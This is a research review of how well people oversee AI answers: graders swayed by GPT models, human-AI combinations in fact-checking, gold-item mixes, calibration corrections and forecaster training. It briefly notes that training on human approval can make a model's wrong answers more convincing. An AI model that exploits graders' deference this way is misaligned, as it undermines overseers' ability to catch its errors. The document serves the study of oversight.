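For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions with two options each. For each one, they estimated how likely each option was to be correct, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, then estimated the probabilities again. The model's direct answers, collected beforehand, were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. The researchers told people that the assistant was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to cross-examine it. They gave no labelled examples or outcome feedback.

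Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 56% to 69%, according to the researchers' regression. The raw final accuracy was 71%. People would have done better by always accepting the model's direct answer, which was right on 75% of the questions.

The conversation raised the probability that people gave to the model's direct answer from about 53% to 81%. The average shift would move someone from 50% to 82% if the model was right, and from 50% to 69% if it was wrong. So people could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but on average they still became more confident in the wrong ones.

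Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations after which people gave the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. People would not get these clues from a more consistent model, even if its answers were wrong.

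### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants in this study first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. They moved less towards the model's direct answer than the other half did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the other half, but the arguments did not significantly increase the gain from talking to the model. The participants who read the arguments also had a significantly worse Brier score, at 0.376 against 0.329.

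Recchia and colleagues say that people who had not read the arguments got better Brier scores because they mostly deferred to the model, with high confidence, and the model was usually right. The Brier score rewards this, but might not if the model were right less often. This explanation is more convincing than the idea that reading both sides harmed people's judgement.

The score can be very misleading here, as an extreme example shows. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. One grader gives every answer a 75% chance of being correct, without reading any of them, and scores 0.1875. A second grader gives 55% to each of the 75 correct answers and 45% to each of the 25 wrong ones. This grader has separated the answers perfectly and would make no mistakes if asked for plain verdicts, but scores 0.2025, which is worse. The first grader scores better with perfect calibration and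 no discrimination because the second grader's probabilities are so close to 50% that the calibration error outweighs the perfect discrimination.

A team that chose between these graders by Brier score would pick the one who catches no errors. It is therefore important for oversight studies to report accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, as Recchia and colleagues did.

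### Twenty minutes of research

People in the first study spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated their probabilities, read an answer by GPT-4, whose answers were right 75% of the time, and stated their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving their final probabilities. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In the procedure the paper describes, nobody learned the right answers between questions.

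The lists did not help. People who had them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people without them. Experts who reviewed the lists thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, the research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened with a later group of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what people already believe. Participants who found support for any of the model's claims may have counted it as support for the conclusion.

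This explanation is plausible, but another possibility is that some of the sources people found were themselves misleading, especially on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Ruling this out would require knowing how people's beliefs changed on the same questions when they had not seen the model's answer. Only ten people in the study worked without the model, which is too few to settle this.

The ten people who did not see the model's answers were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else, but their scores varied more. The standard deviation was 12 points without the model and 4 to 6 points with it. Two of the ten, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others got 50% and 58%. Scores would cluster more closely with the model if most people who saw its answers ended up agreeing with them, because anyone who always agreed would score exactly 75%.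 The model's answers may have helped the weakest graders and held back the strongest, although ten people are weak evidence for either effect.

Recchia and colleagues expect graders to be similarly swayed whenever they can guess what the model would say. If so, raw examples could do harm by giving graders a favourable impression of the model before they start. Outcome feedback might not prevent this, since Jones and colleagues found that a good track record made people more willing to give up a right answer.

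### Combining human and AI verdicts

When an AI grader is more accurate than people on average, people can still help if they are more accurate on some items. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. In the first round, 475 people did this with online research but no AI help.

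The AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences.

However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the true gain may be a little smaller.

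This method depends entirely on the AI's confidence. Raters also rated their own confidence on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues did not use these ratings in their analysis. In principle, graders' self-knowledge could improve the combination in two ways.

Calibration matters if the team takes stated confidence at face value. Suppose that an answer is equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, and that the grader and the AI make their mistakes independently. The best rule then gives a verdict that is right with probability $p$ a weight of

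$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and sides with the greater weight when the two disagree. A grader who is right 70% of the time should get a weight of 0.85, and an AI that is right 80% of the time should get 1.39, so the AI should win. But if the grader claims to be 90% sure and the team believes it, the grader's weight becomes 2.20 and the grader wins. The AI would have been right in 63% of these disagreements.

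Metacognitive sensitivity matters because it shows which human verdicts to use. For example, an AI might judge 60 of 100 answers correctly and a human grader 70. If the grader is equally confident about every answer, the team can do no better than to use all the grader's verdicts and get 70 right. But the grader might instead be sure about 50 answers, and right on 45 of them, and unsure about the other 50, and right on 25. If the AI is right 60% of the time on both halves, the team can use the AI's verdicts for the second half and get 75 right. Correcting general overconfidence would not produce this gain.

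### Showing graders the AI's evidence or its verdict

In a second round, Jain and colleagues showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. The table shows accuracy on the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. The lowest figure, for people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict when it was wrong, is an approximation derived from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
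|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67% | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73% | 79% | 64% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 70% | 86% | 45% |

Showing people only the evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict moved people's judgements towards the AI's in both cases, much as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in the confirmation-bias studies. When the researchers combined the AI's verdicts with a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

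These gains did not last into a later round, in which people without AI help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. On the 280 difficult sentences, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy from 74% to 70%.

Jain and colleagues attribute the raters' improvement to practice on this task and similar ones. They describe no feedback on individual sentences, so the raters may have improved by nearly 8 points from raw examples and their own research. A change in who took part could also explain some of the rise.

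### Better-calibrated people gain more from AI help

People who know how accurate they are should also know when to follow a more accurate AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. Their 732 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, and stated the probability that each person was over 21. A randomly chosen group saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. They knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Nobody received outcome feedback.

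The researchers measured each participant's ability and calibration on photographs shown without AI help. They measured ability as the share of correct verdicts, and calibration mainly as the size of the participant's overconfidence or underconfidence.

AI help raised accuracy on average, especially for people with low ability. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the help. If the average gain were 5 percentage points, for example, they would gain 6. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. Calibration likely matters because overconfident people override an accurate AI, while underconfident people defer too readily to an inaccurate one.

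This supports giving graders performance feedback only indirectly, because Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned AI help but not calibration. Well-calibrated people may differ from others in ways that also help them use AI, such as paying closer attention. To find out whether training would have the same effect, researchers would have to improve some people's calibration and compare how much they and others gain from AI. The type of improvement would matter too. The courses and calibration graphs that made people more cautious about everything would help overconfident graders defer to AI, but could lead underconfident ones to follow an AI that is worse than they are.

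### Noticing an error and changing a rating

Graders who check an AI's verdict have to notice when it is wrong, then decide whether to change their own. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both steps in *EduPanel*, a study of an AI grader of the same name that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos without it, on ten qualities each. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

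The researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that some errors had been planted, and never showed them which scores were right. They compared 26 planted errors with 80 scores that were within a point of the reference score.

The experts often noticed the planted errors. On a five-point scale of agreement, they gave them an average of 2.7, compared with 3.9 for the correct scores. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77. If agreement of 1 or 2 counts as rejection, they rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. This corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about −0.7, which is a strong leaning towards acceptance. They caught 55% of errors of four points, but only 29% of errors of two points.

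The experts seldom changed their own ratings, however, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But an expert whose first rating was sensible should keep it after seeing a bad AI score, so a low revision rate is partly a good sign in those cases. It is more of a concern where the AI was right and the expert's first rating was wrong. On the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's output, though rating the same videos twice may also have helped.

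If this pattern is common, a team that records only graders' final ratings would lose information. Asking graders separately how much they agree with the AI could show which of its outputs need to be checked again.

### Where the right answers come from

Labelled examples and outcome feedback both need correct labels, which are scarcest where graders most need help. Most of the studies above relied on experts or trained specialists for these labels. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. Michael and colleagues took their questions from an existing collection, choosing ones where several readers with unlimited time had all agreed on the answer. But the debaters, who had read the stories, still called the official answer arguable in 10% of cases and leaned towards calling it wrong in another 3%.

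Experts can also all miss the same error. One biology video in the EduPanel study placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. EduPanel flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so a label based on their majority verdict would have been wrong.

For some tasks, a computer can supply the label. Recchia and colleagues used software to generate grammatical Lojban sentences, scrambled the words to make ungrammatical ones, and confirmed both with a parser. A proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is valid, and tests can show that a program gives the right output for certain inputs. These labels are consistent and take little effort to produce, but they may cover less than the grader has to judge. A valid proof may prove a slightly different statement from the intended one, and a program that passes every test may fail on an input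 that nobody tried.

Planting an error in a good answer provides a label even when graders would struggle to find the error, because the person who planted it knows it is there. But planted errors may not resemble the model's own mistakes. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that experts could verify from the video, and dropped any that required outside knowledge. This made the labels trustworthy but removed the errors graders are least able to catch, so an area of 0.77 may be too high for real mistakes.

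Planting errors also makes them more common than they are in real work, which can make graders too strict. In that study the researchers altered 34 of 120 scores, but only 6 of the other 86 were more than a point from the reference.

All these labels describe the model that produced the examples. Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, so old labelled examples may mislead graders about a newer model. Visual signs of AI-made pictures can go out of date in the same way.

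### From checkable answers to uncheckable ones

A team could train graders on answers that a computer or an expert can check, hoping that the graders also get better at judging answers that neither can check. Bowman and colleagues suggested a similar design, in which people practise on one task before being tested on another. None of the oversight studies described here did this. Michael and colleagues call it an open problem whether judges stay accurate and well calibrated on much harder questions.

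Related experiments had mixed results. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's calibration training carried over to some tasks but not others. In Haddara and Rahnev's experiment, people who had received feedback on letters were no less biased when they judged colours. These results suggest that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are, and checkable and uncheckable answers may differ in important ways. Someone who learns to reject code that fails on unusual inputs has learned little about judging an essay on economic policy. A general habit, such as looking for contradictions within an answer, might carry over better.

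Calibration could get worse even if the habits carry over. Answers that are easy to check are often also easy to judge. Suppose graders are right on 80% of the checkable answers, feedback has brought their confidence to 80%, and they then move to answers that nobody can check, on which they are right only 60% of the time. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues compared, people's confidence changed less than half as much as their accuracy when questions got harder. If the graders behave in the same way, their confidence will fall by less than 10 points, leaving them more than 10 points overconfident, which the earlier feedback would not have shown them.

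Researchers could use sandwiching to test transfer, because they can know answers that the graders cannot check. They could have two groups judge the same programs, all with reliable tests, and give only one group outcome feedback. Both groups would then judge answers on, say, medicine or law, for which only the researchers have expert labels. If the group that received feedback was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or had a better idea of which of its verdicts to doubt, that would be evidence that learning on checkable items carries over.

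## Pooled results and evidence from working labellers and forecasters

Most experiments on feedback last an hour or two and involve no more than a few hundred people. Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments and can reveal effects too small for any one of them to detect. Field experiments can show whether feedback and training still make a difference when people do real work, sometimes for months.

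### Human–AI experiments with and without feedback

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone and the two did together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

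Synergy means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. One of the pooled studies tested an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks, and found synergy on only one. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help, which was better than either alone.

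To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{m_{\text{together}}-m_{\text{best alone}}}{s}$$

Here $m$ is an average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The part in brackets corrects a slight upward bias in small samples. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of −0.2 means the combination did about 2 points worse than the better of the two alone.

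The average $g$ for synergy was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed people alone by 0.64. On average, then, the AI helped people, but using only the stronger of the two would have been better still. Synergy was positive (0.46) when people were better than the AI and negative (−0.54) when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves over the AI. If that is right, graders will add less as models overtake them. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

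Berger and colleagues suspected the results were poor because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, no practice, about 30 trials and no outcome feedback. Only 10 papers gave outcome feedback in any condition. The table shows the estimated synergy with and without outcome feedback. Here a high Bayes factor is evidence that synergy differs from zero, and a value near 1 is no evidence either way.

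| Conditions | Results pooled | Synergy ($g$) | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 0.92 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 17.1 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 4.0 |

Across all the papers, there was weak evidence that feedback was associated with higher synergy (a Bayes factor of 2.4). The evidence was much stronger where people also saw explanations (a Bayes factor of 21), with an estimated difference in synergy of 0.60 and an interval from 0 to 0.94. Where people saw no explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people check how reliable the AI is.

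This idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation between studies. None of the 74 papers compared people who received feedback with people who did not, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results for other reasons, such as participants who were more skilled relative to the AI, which matters a great deal for synergy. Berger and colleagues added the original meta-analysis's moderators to their model one at a time, and feedback was still associated with higher synergy each time. But these checks can't rule out that several differences together, or one that nobody recorded, explain the result. Also, only four papers had conditions with both explanations and feedback.

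Synergy is also a poor measure of what people learned. If the AI performs better than the person, someone who often wrongly overrules it has negative synergy, but can raise it to zero just by always accepting the AI's choices. Positive synergy requires some ability to tell when to overrule the AI, but the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero. The difference between −0.31 and 0.30 could therefore be partly or mostly a difference in general trust. When Ahn and colleagues varied feedback experimentally, the feedback raised trust more than accuracy.

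The pooled results cover only how well people did the task, not their calibration or metacognitive sensitivity. Most are averages over all trials, so they don't show whether people learned along the way. Berger and colleagues looked at individual trials from three studies that had published them, and found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when something on the screen indicated when the AI was likely to be right.

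### When feedback makes people worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 comparisons between people who received information about their performance and people who did not. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons, although psychologists had long assumed that it nearly always helps.

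Chance explains only some of the negative effects. The comparisons averaged about 39 observations each, so if the true effect were always 0.41, about one in ten would come out negative by chance.

Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), explain the rest mainly by where feedback directs people's attention. After hearing their result, people who think about the task can correct their mistakes, while those who think about themselves, such as how they compare with others, have less attention left for the task and may be upset. In line with this, feedback helped less when it came with praise or destructive criticism. On average, it helped equally whether it reported success or failure.

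Feedback also helped less when the task was complex or unfamiliar. This is discouraging for grading, where the answers are often long and new graders need the most help. Kluger and DeNisi recommend giving feedback only with a goal, because a goal keeps attention on the task. A grader's goal might be to catch eight of the next ten planted errors. Showing graders their progress towards that goal is probably safer than showing them their rank among all graders.

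Their theory covers motivation but not what people learn from feedback, so it can't be used to predict whether graders will discover new warning signs. But outcome feedback does seem to have hurt learning in some early tests. In 1950 Sidney Pressey reported on a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right. It improved learning in most cases but reduced it in some, including Russian vocabulary. According to Kluger and DeNisi, an influential 1956 review cited the improvement but left out the exceptions.

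### Changing the mix of gold items

A platform that gives its graders feedback must choose how many of the gold items are bad. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of that choice on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous.

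A third of the pictures were gold items, after which people saw the correct answer. The rest were unlabelled, gave no feedback and did not count towards the prizes. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled pictures showed blasts. The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups, which differed in two ways:

- Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the gold items.
- People either answered yes or no, or used a slider to state the probability of a blast.

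When 20% of the gold items were blasts, people missed 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled pictures and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the other cells as blasts. When half the gold items were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more of the other cells, so the two error rates were much closer.

The gold items therefore changed how people judged the unlabelled pictures, even though everyone saw the same mix of those pictures. Misses and false alarms changed in opposite directions, which is consistent with a shift in response bias like that in the laboratory experiments on rare targets. The researchers did not report $d'$, so it is unclear whether discrimination also changed.

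It's also unclear why people changed their standard. They may have believed that blasts were more common than they were. But only the gold items affected the prizes, so even someone who knew how common blasts were should have chosen the threshold that worked best on a half-and-half mix. Every group received feedback, so the experiment shows the effect of the mix, not of feedback itself.

An organisation that mostly fears missed errors can easily make graders stricter by using a balanced set of gold items. However, the graders' results on those items are a misleading estimate of their accuracy on real work. Epping and colleagues therefore recommend measuring performance on one set of gold items with the real mix, and giving feedback on another set with whatever mix produces the desired behaviour.

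Adding more graders is not a reliable alternative. Epping and colleagues also re-analysed an earlier experiment in which students did the same task without feedback during the main part but knew how common blasts were. When only 10% of cells were blasts, individual students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. Voting corrects only the mistakes that most voters avoid, so it can reinforce a mistake that most of them make.

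The labels' errors also carried over to AI models. When 20% of the gold items were blasts and people answered yes or no, the combined labels missed 28% of the blasts in the unlabelled pictures. Image-recognition models trained on those labels missed 24% of the blasts in new pictures. A company that trains a model on its graders' verdicts could similarly pass on their leniency to the model.

### Correcting the numbers instead of the people

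If graders state probabilities, a platform can leave the graders as they are and correct the numbers afterwards. Epping and colleagues did this with a formula that is linear in log odds:

$$\log\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $f(p)$ is the corrected one. An $\alpha$ below 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, and an $\alpha$ above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. $\beta$ moves them all up or down. The researchers chose the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fitted the answers on the gold items, then applied the formula to the unlabelled items.

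Setting $\alpha = 0.39$ and $\beta = 0$ would turn the overconfident grader B's 90% into 70% and 10% into 30%, which is the correction B needs. But B still couldn't say which verdicts to recheck. The formula keeps a person's answers in the same order as long as $\alpha$ is positive, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

Epping and colleagues applied the correction to each person's answers, then again to averages of nine people's corrected answers. The table shows the results when 20% of the gold items were blasts. A picture counted as a blast if its probability of being one was above 50%.

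| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individuals, each corrected | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine people's yes-or-no answers combined | 28% | Below 3% |
| Nine corrected people averaged | About 55% | Below 3% |
| Nine corrected people averaged, then corrected again | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting individuals greatly increased the number of missed blasts. Epping and colleagues call this overcorrection and suggest that each person saw too few gold items to give stable estimates. Someone who labelled the minimum of 200 pictures saw about 67 gold items, and only about 13 of those were blasts.

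But good calibration would have a similar effect even with unlimited data. When only one cell in five is a blast, a doubtful cell is probably healthy, so a well-calibrated grader gives it less than a 50% chance of being a blast and the platform counts it as healthy. Total mistakes fell from roughly 17 per 100 cells to roughly 14. The problem is the 50% cut-off. If missing a blast is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the platform should count every cell above 20% as a blast.

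The average of nine people's corrected answers was too low for a different reason. Suppose 20% of cells are blasts, and two people with independent evidence each raise their estimate for a certain cell from 20% to 40%. Their combined evidence justifies about 64%, but the average of their answers is still 40%. In an example the researchers plotted, about three-quarters of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

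The second correction, fitted to the averages, mostly fixed this. It produced the best-calibrated labels with either mix of gold items, while correcting only the individual answers produced the worst. Epping and colleagues did not apply the second correction to averages of uncorrected answers, so correcting the individual answers first may have been unnecessary.

The intelligence analysts' calibration course took hours and made them more underconfident on one task. The formula, by contrast, takes no time from the graders, can raise confidence as well as lower it, and does not depend on their motivation. But a single formula adjusts every "90%" the same way, so if a platform fits it on hard answers, it may make graders' well-calibrated ratings on easy ones underconfident. The platform also needs fresh gold items to refit the formula whenever the model or the mix of answers changes. And the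 graders stay miscalibrated, so they will keep misjudging when to look something up or ask for help.

### Four years of training forecasters

The longest trials of training come from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In each of four tournaments, volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as a Russian missile test before a given date. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people in the first two years.

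*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports trials in which the organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course of less than an hour. The course taught general methods, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, averaging several estimates and watching for common biases. All forecasters, trained or not, could see their own score and rank. The trials therefore measure the effect of adding training to performance feedback, not the effect of feedback alone.

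The table gives average Brier scores on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. For yes-or-no questions, these are twice as large as scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Tournament | Untrained people | Trained people | Score without training | Score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 152 | 232 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
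| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The first year's two courses, one on probability and one on imagining scenarios, worked about equally well. The trained forecasters' lead over untrained ones was significant every year, after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each person answered. They were still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament.

People who came back stayed in the same group, so the four results are not fully independent. The newcomers in each later year provide a cleaner test. Trained newcomers beat untrained ones by 10%, 3% and 7%, and none of these differences was significant alone. But pooling the newcomers' adjusted scores gives a difference of nearly three standard errors, so the benefit of training is unlikely to be due to chance.

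People seem to have learned much less from a year of seeing outcomes and scores. In the second tournament, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers had the same average score, 0.39. In the third, the untrained veterans did slightly worse than the newcomers (0.36 against 0.33, where lower is better). These scores show no sign that long experience with feedback made people more accurate, though the comparison was not randomised, since veterans chose to return. The long delay before many outcomes may have made them hard to learn from.

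### What the forecasters improved at

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that probability training improved forecasters' calibration and discrimination in the tournament's first two years. The forecasters estimated the probability of geopolitical events, not the reliability of their own forecasts, so this result does not show whether they knew which of their forecasts to doubt.

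Chang and colleagues attribute the improvement in both calibration and discrimination to reduced overconfidence. This explains the better calibration well but the better discrimination less well, because a forecaster who only moved every probability towards 50% would leave the forecasts in the same order. The course also taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, which could have given them new information about each question. In that respect it resembled the art history lecture, which improved discrimination, but the course also warned people about overconfidence.

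The trials did not test the parts of the course separately. In the last tournament, trained forecasters could mark which of the taught methods they had used. Forecasts were more accurate when people explained them by comparison with similar events, and less accurate when people explained them with a review of past mistakes, probably because people review their mistakes after doing badly. The favourable result for comparisons could have a similar problem, since people may find comparisons easiest to use on questions that have obvious ones.

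Trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often than untrained ones, most clearly in the third tournament, when they averaged 4.3 forecasts per question against 1.9. Statistical models suggest that this extra effort accounted for part of the benefit of training in the first and third tournaments, but not clearly in the other two. A grader usually judges an answer once, with no later news to consider, so that part of the benefit may not carry over to grading.

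### Who takes part, and what they choose to judge

The working labellers and volunteer forecasters in these experiments had reasons to care about doing well. DiagnosUs paid the winner of each contest $30, and the forecasters received up to $250 a year. But most labellers won nothing, and the forecasters' payments did not depend on accuracy, so interest and competition probably mattered too. In the last two tournaments, two-thirds of the forecasters had done some graduate study. A course that works for volunteers like these may help less with graders who are paid by the item and want to finish quickly.

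Participants could also drop out. Epping and colleagues excluded everyone who labelled fewer than 200 pictures, and Chang and colleagues excluded everyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer. If training drove away the less committed forecasters, the remaining trained group would look better even if the course had taught them nothing. Between 67 and 75 people remained in each of the four DiagnosUs groups, so a large difference in drop-out is less likely there.

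The forecasters also chose their own questions, and in the third year the course advised them to pick subjects where they had an advantage. The researchers adjusted for difficulty by comparing each forecast with other people's on the same question, which corrects for choosing questions that are easy for everyone but not for choosing questions that suit one's own knowledge. Some of that year's 6% improvement could therefore reflect better choices of question instead of better judgement. Graders who have to judge whatever appears next could not benefit in this way, although a platform could let them skip subjects they know little about.

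The two projects also tested different kinds of transfer. On DiagnosUs, the effect of the gold items carried over to unlabelled pictures of the same kind within the same contest. For months, the forecasters applied general advice to new questions on many subjects, which is a harder test and more like judging a model's answers to unfamiliar questions. Every forecasting question the researchers scored eventually had a known answer, and pathologists had labelled all the cells, so neither project shows how training affects judgements of answers that nobody can check.
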